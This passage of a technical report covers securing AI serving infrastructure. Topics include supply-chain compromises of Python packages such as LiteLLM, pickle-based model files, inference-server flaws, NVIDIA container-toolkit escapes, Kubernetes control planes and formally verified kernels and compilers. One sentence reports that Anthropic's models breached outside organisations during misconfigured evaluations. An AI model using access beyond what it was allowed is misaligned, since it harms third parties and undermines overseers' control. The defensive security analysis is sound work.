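| Subject of the proofs | the text of one GPU kernel | a neural network defined in Lean |
| Arithmetic | exact | exact, or 32-bit with rounding |
| Code of the GPU kernel | proved, under the eight assumptions | tested and trusted |
| cuBLAS | outside its scope | tested and trusted |
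| Compiler and assembler | trusted, but not on the list | trusted and on the list |

Someone could in principle combine the two to prove that a GPU kernel's rounded result stays within a stated error bound. The proof would still cover only the PTX or CUDA code. To remove the assembler from the trusted computing base, a checker would have to compare the assembler's output with its input. The checker would need a precise description of the GPU's native instructions, which Nvidia has not fully published.

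## Python packages, machine-learning frameworks and serving software

GPU kernels get their inputs from a Python program. Any package this program imports can read the weights and conversations in the program's memory and change what the program computes.

### What importing a package does

A Python package can run code at three points:

1. Installation. A package that arrives as source code may include a build script, which the installer runs. The installer only unpacks a prebuilt package, called a wheel.
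2. Start-up. Whenever Python starts, it looks in its package directory for files ending in .pth, which normally tell it where to find other packages. It executes any line in them that begins with "import".
3. Import. When a program imports a package, Python executes the package's main file from top to bottom, including any imports in that file.

In March 2026, attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a gateway that forwards requests to many companies' language models. Willison (2026), in *Malicious litellm_init.pth in litellm 1.82.8*, explains that the first version hid the malicious code in an ordinary module, so it ran only if a program imported that module. The second version also had a .pth file. Coopersmith (2026), in *litellm pypi packages compromised, infostealer added*, warned that this file ran every time the Python interpreter started. Programs that never used LiteLLM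 would also run it if they shared its package directory.

Once loaded, Python packages can replace each other's functions. Python looks up functions by name, and any code in the process can attach a different function to a name. Monitoring tools do this legitimately, for example to time each network request. A malicious log-formatting package could use the same method, without changing the serving program's own source code, to replace the function that turns tokens into text with one that also keeps a copy of the text.

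Many packages also contain native extensions, which are compiled from languages such as C, C++ or Rust. These extensions share memory with the rest of the process, and Python's bounds checks do not apply inside them. An out-of-bounds write in an image decoder could therefore alter the model's weights or another customer's conversation.

Python once had a restricted mode for running untrusted code inside a program. Python's developers disabled this mode in 2003 because they could not readily fix its security holes. Isolation works between processes, where the operating-system kernel enforces it. An operator can keep a package away from the weights by running it in a separate process, under an account with few rights.

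### Direct and indirect dependencies

Most Python programmers install packages from the Python Package Index (PyPI), a public repository. *PyPitfall* (2025) examined 378,573 of its packages. On average, a package had 2.6 direct dependencies and 129.6 indirect ones. The indirect count includes a package once for each path that leads to it, so the number of different packages is smaller. The longest dependency chains had 23 levels. These figures cover all of PyPI, not just machine-learning packages.

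The study found about 48 million dependency entries that refer to only 57,767 different packages, so each package appears about 830 times on average. A compromise of one popular package can therefore affect many programs whose developers never chose it.

Declared dependencies usually run. *Characterizing Deep Learning Package Supply Chains in PyPI* (2023) reports that 305 of 327 sampled packages that build on TensorFlow imported their declared dependencies, as did 334 of 338 that build on PyTorch. This is consistent with Zhang and Ali-Eldin's finding that workloads use little of the library code they load, because an import executes a package's main file even if the program never calls most of the package's functions.

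For security, the number of people who can publish packages matters as much as the number of packages. The two numbers can differ, because one organisation may control 20 packages and one package may have 20 maintainers. Anyone who can publish a new version of a dependency, or who steals the credentials to do so, can run code on every machine that installs the latest version automatically.

### Compromised releases

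In an earlier case, in December 2024, attackers published two versions of the image-recognition package Ultralytics that mined cryptocurrency on users' computers, according to TechRadar's *Popular Python AI library hacked to deliver malware*. The company behind the package removed them and released a clean version, but users soon reported two more malicious ones.

In 2026, attackers mostly wanted credentials. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a cycle in which malware steals publishing tokens from developers' machines and attackers use the tokens to compromise more packages.

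| Release | Date in 2026 | How long it was available | What the malicious code did |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 | 24 March | 2 hours 32 minutes, or about 40 minutes (accounts differ) | stole credentials |
| telnyx, a package for a telephone service | March | 3 hours 42 minutes | stole credentials |
| mistralai 2.4.6, for Mistral's language models | May | unknown | ran malware on import |
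| LiteLLM 1.107.0 | 21 October | 1 hour 44 minutes on PyPI, 2 hours 34 minutes as a container image | stole credentials and loaded tools for remote control |

The March attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran while building its releases. Attackers compromised Trivy and obtained a token for publishing on PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), they apparently used the token to upload malicious versions of LiteLLM, bypassing the normal release process. These versions searched for cloud keys, database passwords and Kubernetes tokens.

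LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI reports 2 hours 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. PyPI's duration fits the download count better. PyPI recorded more than 119,000 downloads of the malicious versions, or about 780 a minute over 152 minutes. That is a little under half of LiteLLM's normal rate of about 1,700 installations a minute, which is consistent with PyPI's estimate of the share that fetch the newest version automatically. Over 40 minutes, the rate would have been nearly 3,000 downloads a minute, well above the normal total.

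Download counts may overstate the number of victims, since automated systems may install the same package repeatedly, but the damage was still widespread. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that the security company Hudson Rock analysed 153 GB of data stolen in the March attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.

The campaign behind the malicious mistralai release also hit more than 170 JavaScript packages. LiteLLM (2026) was unaffected because it calls Mistral's service directly and never imports the package.

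As a defence, PyPI recommends a "dependency cooldown", a setting that makes the installer ignore any release less than, for example, three days old. Every release in the table with a known duration was gone within four hours. But a cooldown relies on other people installing the release sooner and noticing the problem. PyPI received 13 reports from users about the March versions. A cooldown can also delay urgent security fixes. LiteLLM plans to give customers its most important fixes privately before publishing them, because attackers with AI agents can quickly work out a flaw from its fix.

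Since July 2026, PyPI has also refused new files for releases more than 14 days old, according to a PyPI announcement quoted by Willison (2026). The rule prevents attackers from adding malicious files to old releases that people regard as safe, though nobody is known to have done this.

### Signing, hash-pinning and reproducible builds

With hash-pinning, an operator records the hash of each package file in a lock file, and the installer rejects any file whose hash does not match. A list of version numbers is weaker because it does not identify the files. LiteLLM's official container image was not affected by the March attack because it used pinned dependencies. In October the attackers replaced the container images, so only operators who had pinned an earlier image were safe.

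A signature identifies a file's publisher. The publisher hashes the file and signs the hash with a private key, and the user recomputes the hash and checks the signature. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) describes how Sigstore, a widely used signing system, ties each signature to an online identity and records it in a public log.

After March, LiteLLM also adopted PyPI's "trusted publishing", which replaces long-lived publishing tokens with short-lived ones issued to an approved build process. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a guide on Mozilla.ai's blog, claimed that this "eliminates the attack vector entirely", which is roughly true of stolen publishing tokens. But the October attackers took over the build process itself, and LiteLLM later wrote that its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malicious version.

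IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* lists the other precautions that failed, including signed container images and a publishing account tied to one office laptop. LiteLLM had temporarily widened its release permissions that week so that two engineers could ship fixes every day. According to LiteLLM's first account, the attackers used three engineers' credentials to change the build process, approve the release and delete the logs. The changed process took its source from a repository whose name differed from the real one by one hyphen. LiteLLM has since said that parts of this account were inaccurate or incomplete, so some of these details may be wrong.

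Help Net Security reports that the build records listed the false repository. A program could have caught the substitution by comparing the recorded name with the expected one, but not by checking only that the signature was valid.

In a reproducible build, the same source always produces a bit-for-bit identical file. Anyone can therefore rebuild a package and check that the published file matches its source, which a signature alone doesn't establish. Compilers and packaging tools often insert times, file paths or other details that vary, so developers have to remove these to make a build reproducible.

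| Check | What it establishes | LiteLLM, March | LiteLLM, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash-pinning | the file is the one the operator chose earlier | protected anyone pinned to a clean version | protected anyone pinned to a clean version |
| Signature | who, or which build process, published the file | the attackers bypassed the official process | passed, because the official process signed it |
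| Reproducible build | the file matches a particular source | would have shown a mismatch with the public source | would have shown a mismatch with the official source |

In both cases the public source was clean, so reading it would not have revealed the attack. Rebuilding the package from source would have helped only if someone had done it before installing. If attackers had put their code into the official source, the rebuilt file would have matched the published one.

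Model files can carry signatures too. Gan and Ghodsi argue that operators should check a model each time they load it, since an insider could alter the stored file, and they mention an intern who sabotaged models at ByteDance. Ordinary methods are slow because they hash a file from start to finish on the CPU. This took up to 26 seconds for GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters, and at that rate a model 100 times larger would take about 43 minutes. Their system, Sentry, divides the model into blocks, hashes them in parallel on the GPU and combines the results. It was up to 269 times faster than a CPU-based method. Sentry assumes that the model's provider is honest and has kept its signing process secure, so a model with a hidden backdoor passes the check if the provider signed it.

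### Model files that can run code

For many years, PyTorch users saved models with pickle, Python's built-in format for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding the objects. The instructions can import a function and call it with arguments from the file, so a malicious file can run arbitrary code when someone loads it.

PyTorch's loading function, torch.load, has a weights_only mode that accepts only a short list of operations needed to rebuild model weights. PyTorch's developers recommended this mode for files from untrusted sources, but in April 2025 they disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in versions up to 2.5.1 that let a crafted file run code even in this mode. Version 2.6 fixed the flaw and made weights_only the default. The restricted loader still interprets instructions from the file, so it is safe only if the permitted operations are harmless in every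 combination.

Safetensors, a format from the model-sharing company Hugging Face, avoids instructions altogether. A file begins with the length of a header. The header gives the name, number format, shape and position of each array, and the rest of the file is plain numbers. For an array that occupies the bytes from s to e in a data area of length L, a loader has to check that

0 ≤ s ≤ e ≤ L and e − s = b × d₁ × d₂ × … × dₖ,

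where b is the number of bytes per number and d₁ to dₖ are the array's dimensions. An array of 4,096 by 4,096 16-bit numbers, for example, must occupy exactly 33,554,432 bytes. With such a short specification, a safetensors loader would be much easier to verify than a pickle loader.

Safetensors makes only the weights file safe to load. Some published models come with Python files that define an unusual architecture, and a user who lets them run is again running a stranger's code.

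### What an inference server adds

At each step, the scheduler of an inference server such as vLLM chooses which requests to process together. New requests can join the batch as soon as others finish, so the mix of customers with data in the same batch changes constantly.

For each conversation, vLLM stores intermediate results, called the key-value cache, so that the model does not have to reprocess earlier tokens. It divides the cache into blocks, typically of 16 tokens, and keeps a table of which blocks belong to which request. This table works much like the GPU page table, but the hardware does not enforce it, because all the blocks belong to one process and the GPU lets that process read any of them. If the server reuses a block too early or enters the wrong block number, one customer's data can affect another's answer.

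Requests can also share blocks on purpose. If two customers' prompts start with the same 1,000 tokens, the server can compute the first 62 full blocks once and use them for both. It finds matching blocks by their hashes. Until a fix in February 2025, these hashes were predictable enough that an attacker could construct a prompt with the same hash as a different text, and the server could then reuse the wrong results. An unusually fast answer may also reveal that someone else recently sent the same text. To prevent this, vLLM lets an operator add a secret value to the hashes so that only requests with the same value share blocks.

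Large models need several GPUs, so the server also passes messages between worker processes, sometimes on different machines. Oligo Security's *ShadowMQ* describes a flaw in this message passing that spread through copied code. Several servers received messages with a function that unpickled whatever arrived, without checking who had sent it. Anyone who could reach the connection could therefore run code on the server.

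| Project | Repair |
|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Stack | a plain data format instead of pickle, October 2024 |
| vLLM | a new engine as the default, May 2025 |
| Nvidia's TensorRT-LLM | a check that the sender knows a secret key, May 2025 |
| Modular's Max Server | a plain data format instead of pickle, June 2025 |
| SGLang | incomplete when Oligo published its report |
| Microsoft's Sarathi-Serve, a research system | none when Oligo published its report |

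In SGLang, the vulnerable file began with "Adapted from vLLM", and Modular had borrowed from both projects. Operators who run two of these servers to guard against flaws in one may therefore have the same flaw in both. The repairs also differ in strength. Switching to a plain data format prevents messages from running code. A secret key only blocks senders who don't have it, so if the server still unpickles messages, an attacker who controls one worker can take over the rest.

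Oligo, which sells protection against such attacks, found thousands of these connections open to the internet and says some clearly belonged to working inference servers. The connections are supposed to be internal, so an operator can block access to them from outside the network as well as update the software.

Network-facing gateways have more ordinary flaws. In some versions of LiteLLM, the code that checks a customer's key passed part of the request unsafely into a database query. LiteLLM (2026) reports fixing this in version 1.83.7. Another flaw let people without an account reach management functions in certain configurations, and a third copied customers' keys into logs. None of these was a memory error of the kind Rust prevents.

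### How PyTorch runs an operation

Most of PyTorch is written in C++ behind a Python front end. When a program multiplies two arrays, the following happens:

1. The Python function passes the arrays to C++ code, which checks the arguments.
2. The dispatcher, a large lookup table, chooses an implementation according to properties of the arrays, such as whether they are in CPU or GPU memory.
3. During training, it first chooses code that records the operation so that PyTorch can calculate gradients later. This code then calls the dispatcher again.
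4. The dispatcher now chooses the C++ operator for the device, which prepares the output and launches a GPU kernel.

PyTorch has about 2,000 operators, counting variants. Its developers declare them in a central file, and scripts generate much of the code that connects them to Python and the dispatcher. A second file lists the gradient formulas, and a mistake there could cause the same kind of fault as the one in FlashAttention. The dispatcher is another place where packages can replace each other's functions, because they can add entries to it or override existing ones.

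Programmers can also use PyTorch's compiler, torch.compile. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes its three stages. TorchDynamo examines the Python program as it runs and extracts a graph of its array operations. TorchInductor optimises the graph and generates Triton code for GPUs or C++ for CPUs. Other compilers then turn that code into machine code. vLLM also uses torch.compile.

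### Wrong results without an error

A silent defect gives a wrong result without an error message. Li and colleagues looked at 296 reports that PyTorch's developers marked high-priority over one year. Of these, 138 concerned torch.compile, and 57 of those were about wrong results, almost as many as were about crashes. One such defect kept OLMo, an openly developed language model, from training properly.

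The researchers then searched two years of closed reports on torch.compile. From 2,542 candidates, they selected 116 confirmed silent defects with a known cause:

| Part of the compiler | Defects | Common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Translating operators into simpler ones and into low-level code | 44 | unhandled boundary cases, changes in numerical precision |
| Managing memory | 39 | losing track of arrays that share memory, wrong memory layout |
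| Capturing and reusing the graph | 23 | missing part of the program's logic, reusing a graph after conditions have changed |
| Other | 10 | |

The most common kind, with 25 cases, involved operations that change an array in place. Suppose x holds 1, 2, 3 and y is a view of its first two entries, so y shares x's memory. If the program adds 10 to x in place, y should become 11, 12. A compiler that fails to track the shared memory may return the old values of y, 1, 2.

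These defects were in official releases, so a correctly signed and hash-pinned copy of PyTorch would contain them too. The five best existing testing tools together detected only 33.8% of the defects in a benchmark drawn from the study, and none of those in graph capture and reuse. The researchers built AlignGuard, which uses a language model to alter existing tests to resemble the conditions behind known defects. It found 23 new defects. PyTorch's developers confirmed all of them and rated 14 as high-priority.

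Other frameworks have silent defects as well. *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021) reproduced 77 in TensorFlow after its researchers inspected 1,168 reports.

Silent defects are hard to find automatically because a testing tool needs to know the right answer. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) sorts them into nine categories and argues that no universal check could catch them all. Each category needs its own. To check a gradient, for example, a tool can compare it with the estimate

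(f(x + h) − f(x − h)) / 2h.

For f(x) = x³ at x = 2 with h = 0.01, this gives 12.0001, close to the true value of 12. The check would catch a wrong gradient formula, but not a function whose output and gradient are both wrong but consistent with each other.

Even a correct framework can run a faulty training program. *torchtest2* (2026), a study of a tool that checks PyTorch models before training, examined 27 known silent bugs from two collections. In 21 of them, the cause was outside the model, where the tool could not detect it. Some causes were in the user's program, such as shuffling inputs and labels separately so that they no longer matched. Others were in compilers, software for training on many machines, or data transfers between GPUs.

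## Containers and cluster orchestration

An attacker who takes over a serving process, for example through a malicious Python package, gets that process's rights. On most AI servers the process runs in a container, so how much further the attacker can go depends on the container.

### What a container isolates and what it shares

Linux containers combine several separate kernel features. Namespaces give a group of processes its own view of the file system, the network and the list of running programs. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time those processes can use and which device files they can open. Other settings remove administrator rights or block particular system calls.

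All containers on a host share its operating-system kernel, which enforces these limits, so a program can break out through any suitable flaw it can reach in Linux or the GPU driver. Cybernews' *Onslaught of Linux kernel bugs forces cyber pros to rethink security boundaries* quotes a security company's count of 5,976 Linux vulnerabilities published so far in 2026. The count exaggerates the danger, because Linux's developers give a vulnerability number to almost any fix that might affect security. One flaw the article describes, patched in July, is useful only to a program with network administration rights. Ordinary containers lack these rights, but operators grant them to some, so a program could use the flaw to escape from one container but not from another on the same host.

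### How a container gets a GPU

To use a GPU, a program in a container needs the driver's device files and libraries. The libraries have to come from the host because they must match the release of the host's driver, which the image's builder could not know.

The NVIDIA Container Toolkit runs on the host with administrator rights while the container is starting. According to Edera, the toolkit places the device files in the container, changes the device rules so that the container may open them, and makes the host's driver libraries appear in the container's file system. From then on, the program in the container calls the host's driver directly. The container's file system is the risky part, because a customer may have chosen the files in it.

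In Kubernetes, a separate plug-in reports how many GPUs each machine has and allocates them. Nvidia's Multi-Instance GPU feature can divide a GPU into partitions with separate memory controllers, but the partition sizes are fixed, and a large model needs all of a GPU's memory.

### Flaws in the toolkit

Researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, were investigating whether customers who share a GPU could read each other's prompts and models. They put this question aside when they saw how many ways Nvidia's container toolkit might let an attacker escape a container. In September 2024 they reported CVE-2024-0132: the toolkit checked something in the container's file system and used it later, so a crafted image could change it in between. Whoever controlled the image could read the host's entire file system and then take over the machine. Nvidia released a fix within four weeks, but Trend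 Micro's *Incomplete NVIDIA Patch to CVE-2024-0132 Exposes AI Infrastructure and Data* reports that it left systems open to attack. Tenable's *CVE-2025-23359* describes a follow-up flaw of the same class.

The second critical flaw, CVE-2025-23266, arose because a privileged helper program accepted environment settings from the customer's image. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that a malicious customer of a shared GPU service could gain full control of the host and access the data and models of everyone else on it. Nvidia's bulletin, which CERT-Renater's *Note d'Information No. 2025/VULN454* (2025) reproduces, recommends an update and gives operators the option of switching the helper off. The bulletin also covers a less severe flaw.

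The toolkit had another serious flaw in 2026. AWS's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026) lists 1 July as the date the flaw was published and 20 July as the date it was fixed in Amazon Linux. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* offers no workaround, so operators have to update.

| Flaw | Class | Severity out of 10 | Toolkit version with the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2024-0132 | checking a file and using it later | 9.0, according to CERT-EU's *Critical Vulnerability in NVIDIA Container Toolkit* (2024) | 1.16.2, incomplete |
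| CVE-2025-23266 | privileged program accepts untrusted settings | 9.0 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2025-23267 | privileged program follows a link in the image | 8.5 | 1.17.8 |
| CVE-2026-24260 | checking something and using it later | 8.5 | 1.19.1 |

Container runtimes have similar flaws. Velasco's *Alarming runC Flaws Enable Hackers To Exploit Docker Containers For Root Access* describes three in runC, the program Docker uses to start containers. They let a container redirect runC's file operations to sensitive files on the host. A new version of runC fixes them.

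None of these is a memory error, so rewriting the toolkit in Rust would not have prevented them. A specification could be fairly short. It would require the toolkit to touch only the driver's files on the host and the container's own files during set-up. The proof would have to hold even if a hostile container could change its files at any moment. Nvidia's GPUs avoid the same problem at start-up by copying the firmware loader before checking it.

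The attack arrives inside an image, so a host can be at risk even if nobody can reach it from the internet. Wiz advises operators who run other people's images to add a stronger barrier, such as a separate virtual machine for each customer with the toolkit running inside it.

### The control side of a cluster

Suppose an operator wants eight copies of a vLLM server, each with one GPU. In Kubernetes this takes five steps:

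1. The operator sends a description of the eight copies to the API server, which checks who is asking and whether the access rules allow the request.
2. The API server stores the description in a database, usually one called etcd.
3. Controllers, programs that each look after one kind of object, compare the description with what exists and create records for whatever is missing.
4. The scheduler assigns each copy to a machine with a free GPU.
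5. An agent on that machine, the kubelet, reads the assignment and has the container runtime start the program.

The kubelet normally runs with administrator rights and starts whatever containers are specified in the API server's records. Anyone with unrestricted write access to those records can run any program on any machine in the cluster, even in a container with the host's entire file system mounted. They can then copy the weights, read other customers' data or replace the serving program with an altered one, so the control plane belongs to the trusted computing base for all three properties.

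The database also holds passwords and keys, in records that Kubernetes calls Secrets. By default these are stored unencrypted, so a stolen backup would reveal them all. Operators can turn on encryption or use an outside key service. HashiCorp released a plug-in for the latter in August 2026, according to Cloud Native Now (2026). Encryption does not protect Secrets from someone allowed to start containers in the same part of the cluster, because a container can load the Secrets stored there.

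Kubernetes also gives each container a token for accessing the API server unless the operator turns this off. The malware in LiteLLM's March releases searched for these tokens. A thief can use a stolen token to do whatever the cluster's access rules allow, which may range from almost nothing to full control of the cluster.

Many training runs instead use a batch scheduler such as Slurm, which can hold a job until enough machines are free and then start it on all of them. Its agent on each machine normally runs as administrator so that it can start jobs under any user's account. The machines usually share one secret key, which they use to confirm users' identities to each other. An intruder with administrator rights on a single machine can read the key and submit jobs as any user.

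### Verified controllers

Researchers have verified a few Kubernetes controllers. Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil* (2024), wrote three in Rust, which manage the coordination service ZooKeeper, the message broker RabbitMQ and the log collector FluentBit. They proved them correct with Verus, a tool that turns annotated Rust code into formulas for an automatic solver. The main theorem states that, for every description d,

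□(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d)).

Here desire(d) means that d is the current description of what the cluster should look like, and match(d) means that the cluster fits that description. The sign □ means "now and at all later times" and ◇ means "now or at some later time". So whenever the description stops changing, the cluster eventually matches it and stays that way.

An unverified ZooKeeper controller creates a network service, then a settings record, then the servers. If it crashes after creating the service, it restarts, finds the service and proceeds as if the settings record also existed, so it never creates the record. Earlier testing tools had found 70 bugs that kept a controller from ever reaching the desired state. These made up 69% of all the bugs the tools detected, and the theorem rules out all of them.

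Writing and verifying each controller took about 2.5 person-months. Together the controllers have 3,940 lines of executable code and 23,975 lines of proof. The researchers later added 28 features to the FluentBit controller. On average, each feature took less than a day and required changing 19 lines of proof. While working on the RabbitMQ proof, they found that two RabbitMQ clusters could end up with the same name for a network service, and the controller would then rewrite that service back and forth forever. The official, unverified controller had the same bug.

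The theorem depends on four assumptions:

1. Anvil defines "always" and "eventually" correctly.
2. Its model of the controller's surroundings is right. The model includes the network, other controllers and crashes. It allows any number of crashes but assumes that they eventually stop, since a controller that crashed at every step could never finish.
3. The API server behaves as its specification describes.
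4. Verus, its solver, the Rust compiler and the operating system are correct.

Trusted code and specifications total 10,143 lines, more than 2.5 times the executable code of the controllers. About two-thirds of these lines are wrappers that translate Kubernetes data types. The researchers still found one bug in 993 functional tests of the finished controllers, and none in another 854 tests with random crashes.

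For an AI operator, the larger limitation is that the theorem guarantees only that something good eventually happens, whereas confidentiality and isolation require that certain things never happen. If an intruder changed the description, a verified controller would reliably start the intruder's program. The theorem does help security indirectly, since a controller that gets stuck may never install a security update. Anvil can also be used to prove that something never happens. Sun and colleagues used it to show that their RabbitMQ controller never reduces the number of servers, a change that could lose data.

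Kubernetes' own controllers remain unverified, although a copy of Anvil's documentation on Ecosyste.ms mentions work on them. *Garen* (2026) analysed 51 bugs in which Kubernetes controllers acted on inconsistent information, and found many still unresolved. Developers often rejected proposed fixes because these would have slowed the system or broken existing programs. Kubernetes version 1.36 lets four built-in controllers check how recent their information is (Kubernetes, 2026).

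*Kivi* (2023) takes a less laborious approach, modeling the logic of several controllers and their settings, then searching every order in which they could act. This can reveal two controllers that work against each other, but it doesn't examine the source code, and the number of cases can grow exponentially with the size of the cluster. *Transforming the Hybrid Cloud for Emerging AI Workloads* (2024) proposes replacing Kubernetes' controllers with verified ones step by step and warns that the scheduler may need more advanced methods.

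### Configuration as part of the trusted base

Now suppose that someone had proved the API server correct as well. The theorem would state that for every configuration c, the server allows exactly the set of requests A(c) that the documentation defines. The operator needs to know something else, namely that

A(c) ⊆ P,

where P is the set of requests that the security policy permits. The proof establishes what A(c) is, but whether it lies within P depends on what someone typed into the configuration. The configuration is therefore part of the trusted computing base.

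Isolation has to hold whatever the model's weights are, but it depends on the access rules, so the configuration is part of the trusted computing base even though it is data, like the weights.

The toolkit's first critical flaw also depended on a setting. Tenable's *CVE-2024-0132* notes that it affected the default configuration but not setups using the Container Device Interface, a standard way of describing which devices a container gets. Two operators could therefore run the same version of the toolkit with only one vulnerable.

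Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) reports that researchers at Lava scanned the internet four times and found more than 2,000 servers with an Nvidia monitoring service that anyone could access without a login. The servers had over 12,000 GPUs between them. The service revealed each GPU's model, identity number and workload, which would help an attacker choose a target, but it did not expose weights or conversations. About a quarter of the servers also offered debugging functions through which a stranger could crash the service. The researchers first blamed the operators for enabling these functions, then found them enabled in Nvidia's unmodified container. The unsafe default is Nvidia's mistake, but strangers can exploit it only when an operator exposes the service to the internet.

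In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. If the settings were the only fault, proving the code correct would not have prevented the breaches, because correct code still applies wrong settings. Checking the settings against a written rule, such as "no program in this environment can connect to the internet", might have caught the mistake beforehand.

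### Checking access policies automatically

Cloud providers already use automated reasoning to check access policies. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes et al., 2018) describes Zelkova, a tool that Amazon's cloud division built. Zelkova translates a policy into a logical formula and uses a solver to look for a request that the policy allows but the customer's rule forbids.

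For example, a policy might let an evaluation account read every file whose name starts with "model". The operator's rule is that only the serving account may read the weights, but the weights are in files whose names start with "model-weights". The solver would return a counterexample: a request from the evaluation account to read one of those files. Once the operator corrects the policy, the solver would report that no request breaks the rule. That result covers every possible file name, which no list of test requests could do.

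The reliability of the answer depends on how accurately the tool models the policy language. Amazon's newer language, Cedar, reduces the risk of a mismatch. *How We Built Cedar* (Disselkoen et al., 2024) explains that Cedar's developers wrote a model of the language, proved properties of the model, and then compared the working code with it on large numbers of random inputs. They found four bugs through the proofs and another 21 through the testing.

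Zelkova analyses Amazon's access policies, but a Kubernetes cluster has its own access rules, network rules and container options. The open monitoring services would have passed a check of access policies because they did not authenticate connections. To show that weights cannot leave a cluster, a checker would need a single model of all these settings, and someone would have to keep that model accurate as the cluster changed.

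## What verified system software has cost and what its proofs assume

Proving a whole operating-system kernel, compiler or hypervisor correct takes far more work than checking an access policy, and few teams have done it. Four projects are close to what an AI server needs. seL4 is an operating-system kernel, CompCert is a C compiler, SeKVM is a hypervisor based on Linux's KVM, and the Nitro Isolation Engine is part of the hypervisor on some of Amazon's cloud servers.

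### seL4

seL4 manages memory, schedules programs and passes messages between them, and leaves drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. Klein and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code does what its specification describes. They worked with three descriptions of the system. An abstract specification defines the effect of each system call, a more detailed one adds the data structures and algorithms, and the last is the C code itself, translated into the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL. At each level, they proved that the more detailed description can do only what the less detailed one permits. The proof also shows that the C code never follows a null pointer or writes outside a buffer.

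The seL4 kernel's C code has about 8,700 lines, and its proof has about 200,000. The proof took about 20 person-years, of which nine went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Klein and colleagues estimated that they could verify a similar operating-system kernel in six person-years.

Testing found 16 defects in the C code before the proof of that code began, and the proof found 144 more. Most were slips, such as typing mistakes or misreadings of the specification. Changes to verified code took a lot of work. One new feature added less than 5% to the code but took about 17% as much effort as the original proof, because it affected facts that much of the proof relied on. According to Amazon Science's *Isabelle/HOL*, the proof is now much longer, and seL4's developers have observed no bugs in the verified parts.

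The 2009 proof of seL4 assumes that the compiler, the processor, the start-up code and about 600 lines of assembly code are correct. It covers only one processor core and assumes that no device can use direct memory access to overwrite the kernel's memory. An AI server has dozens of cores and needs direct memory access.

Later work removed one of these assumptions. Sewell and colleagues (2013) proved, function by function, that the machine code an ordinary compiler had produced from seL4 matched the C code. The unverified compiler is therefore outside the trusted computing base for that machine code.

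### CompCert

CompCert removes the compiler from the trusted base in a more general way. Leroy (2009), in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, proved a theorem about every C program that it compiles. If CompCert turns a source program S into machine code C, and S never does anything that the C language leaves undefined, then

behaviours(C) ⊆ behaviours(S).

The two sides need not be equal, because C sometimes leaves a choice to the compiler, such as which of two function calls to make first. If S violates the condition, for example by writing outside an array, C's rules allow any result and the theorem guarantees nothing.

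CompCert consisted of about 42,000 lines written for the proof assistant Rocq, then called Coq. About 14% implemented the compiler, 10% defined the programming languages involved, and the rest were proof. The work took about three person-years. On the processor Leroy tested, programs compiled with CompCert ran about 12% slower than those compiled with GCC using its usual optimisations.

CompCert uses an unverified program to decide which values to keep in the processor's registers, then runs a verified checker that rejects any wrong answer. A checker for Nvidia's assembler could work the same way.

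Anyone relying on the theorem must still trust the definitions of C and of the processor's instructions, Rocq, the tools that turn the Rocq program into an executable, and the assembler and linker. In 2009, they also had to trust the part of CompCert that reads the source text.

### SeKVM

Unlike seL4 and CompCert, which were new programs written to be verified, SeKVM started from existing code. KVM relies on all of Linux, so Linux's 36.2 million lines stayed in the trusted base even when two customers had separate virtual machines. Columbia Engineering's *SeKVM* describes how researchers there moved the functions that enforce security into a small core and verified only that core, a method they call microverification.

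The core runs with more privilege than Linux and controls the page tables that determine which memory each virtual machine can reach. Linux still handles scheduling, devices and everything else, but it must call the core to make any change to a virtual machine's memory. A compromised Linux could stop a virtual machine from running but could not read its memory.

*A Secure and Formally Verified Linux KVM Hypervisor* (Shih-Wei Li et al., 2021) reports a core of about 3,800 lines and a proof effort of two person-years. Real applications ran within about 10% of their speed on ordinary KVM. The theorem covers the confidentiality and integrity of each virtual machine's data, but not timing leaks. A virtual machine also has to encrypt whatever it sends through Linux's disks and network.

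The first proof also assumed that memory writes become visible to all processor cores in a simple, consistent order. Real Arm processors reorder writes to save time. Tao and colleagues (2021) needed a further proof to show that the verified software core remains correct on such hardware.

### The Nitro Isolation Engine

Amazon Web Services (AWS) has run most of its rented virtual machines on a hypervisor named Nitro since 2017. *A few notes on AWS Nitro Enclaves* (2024), an analysis of one Nitro feature by the security company Trail of Bits, had to assume that this hypervisor behaves correctly. The hypervisor isolates customers but also contains device drivers and AWS's business logic, and it had not been designed to be verified.

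AWS therefore separated the isolation logic from the rest, much as the Columbia researchers had done with KVM. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* describes the result as a separation kernel in Rushby's sense. The old hypervisor still decides which virtual machines to create, where to put them and when to run them, but it has lost its privileges. To access a virtual machine's memory or registers, it has to make a hypercall, a call to the engine, which checks the request before acting on it. Mulligan (2025), in *Nitro Isolation Engine*, explains that the engine mainly controls the second stage of address translation. A virtual machine's own operating system translates a program's addresses into what it treats as physical addresses, and the engine's tables translate those into real locations in memory.

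AWS wrote the engine in μRust, a subset of Rust that omits some features that are hard to reason about, such as calls whose target is chosen at run time. The engineers defined the meaning of μRust in Isabelle/HOL, so each function of the engine is also a mathematical object there. When AWS announced the engine in December 2025, Mulligan put the models and proofs at about 260,000 lines. They had grown to 330,000 lines by the time customers could use the engine in 2026.

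#### Contracts for each call

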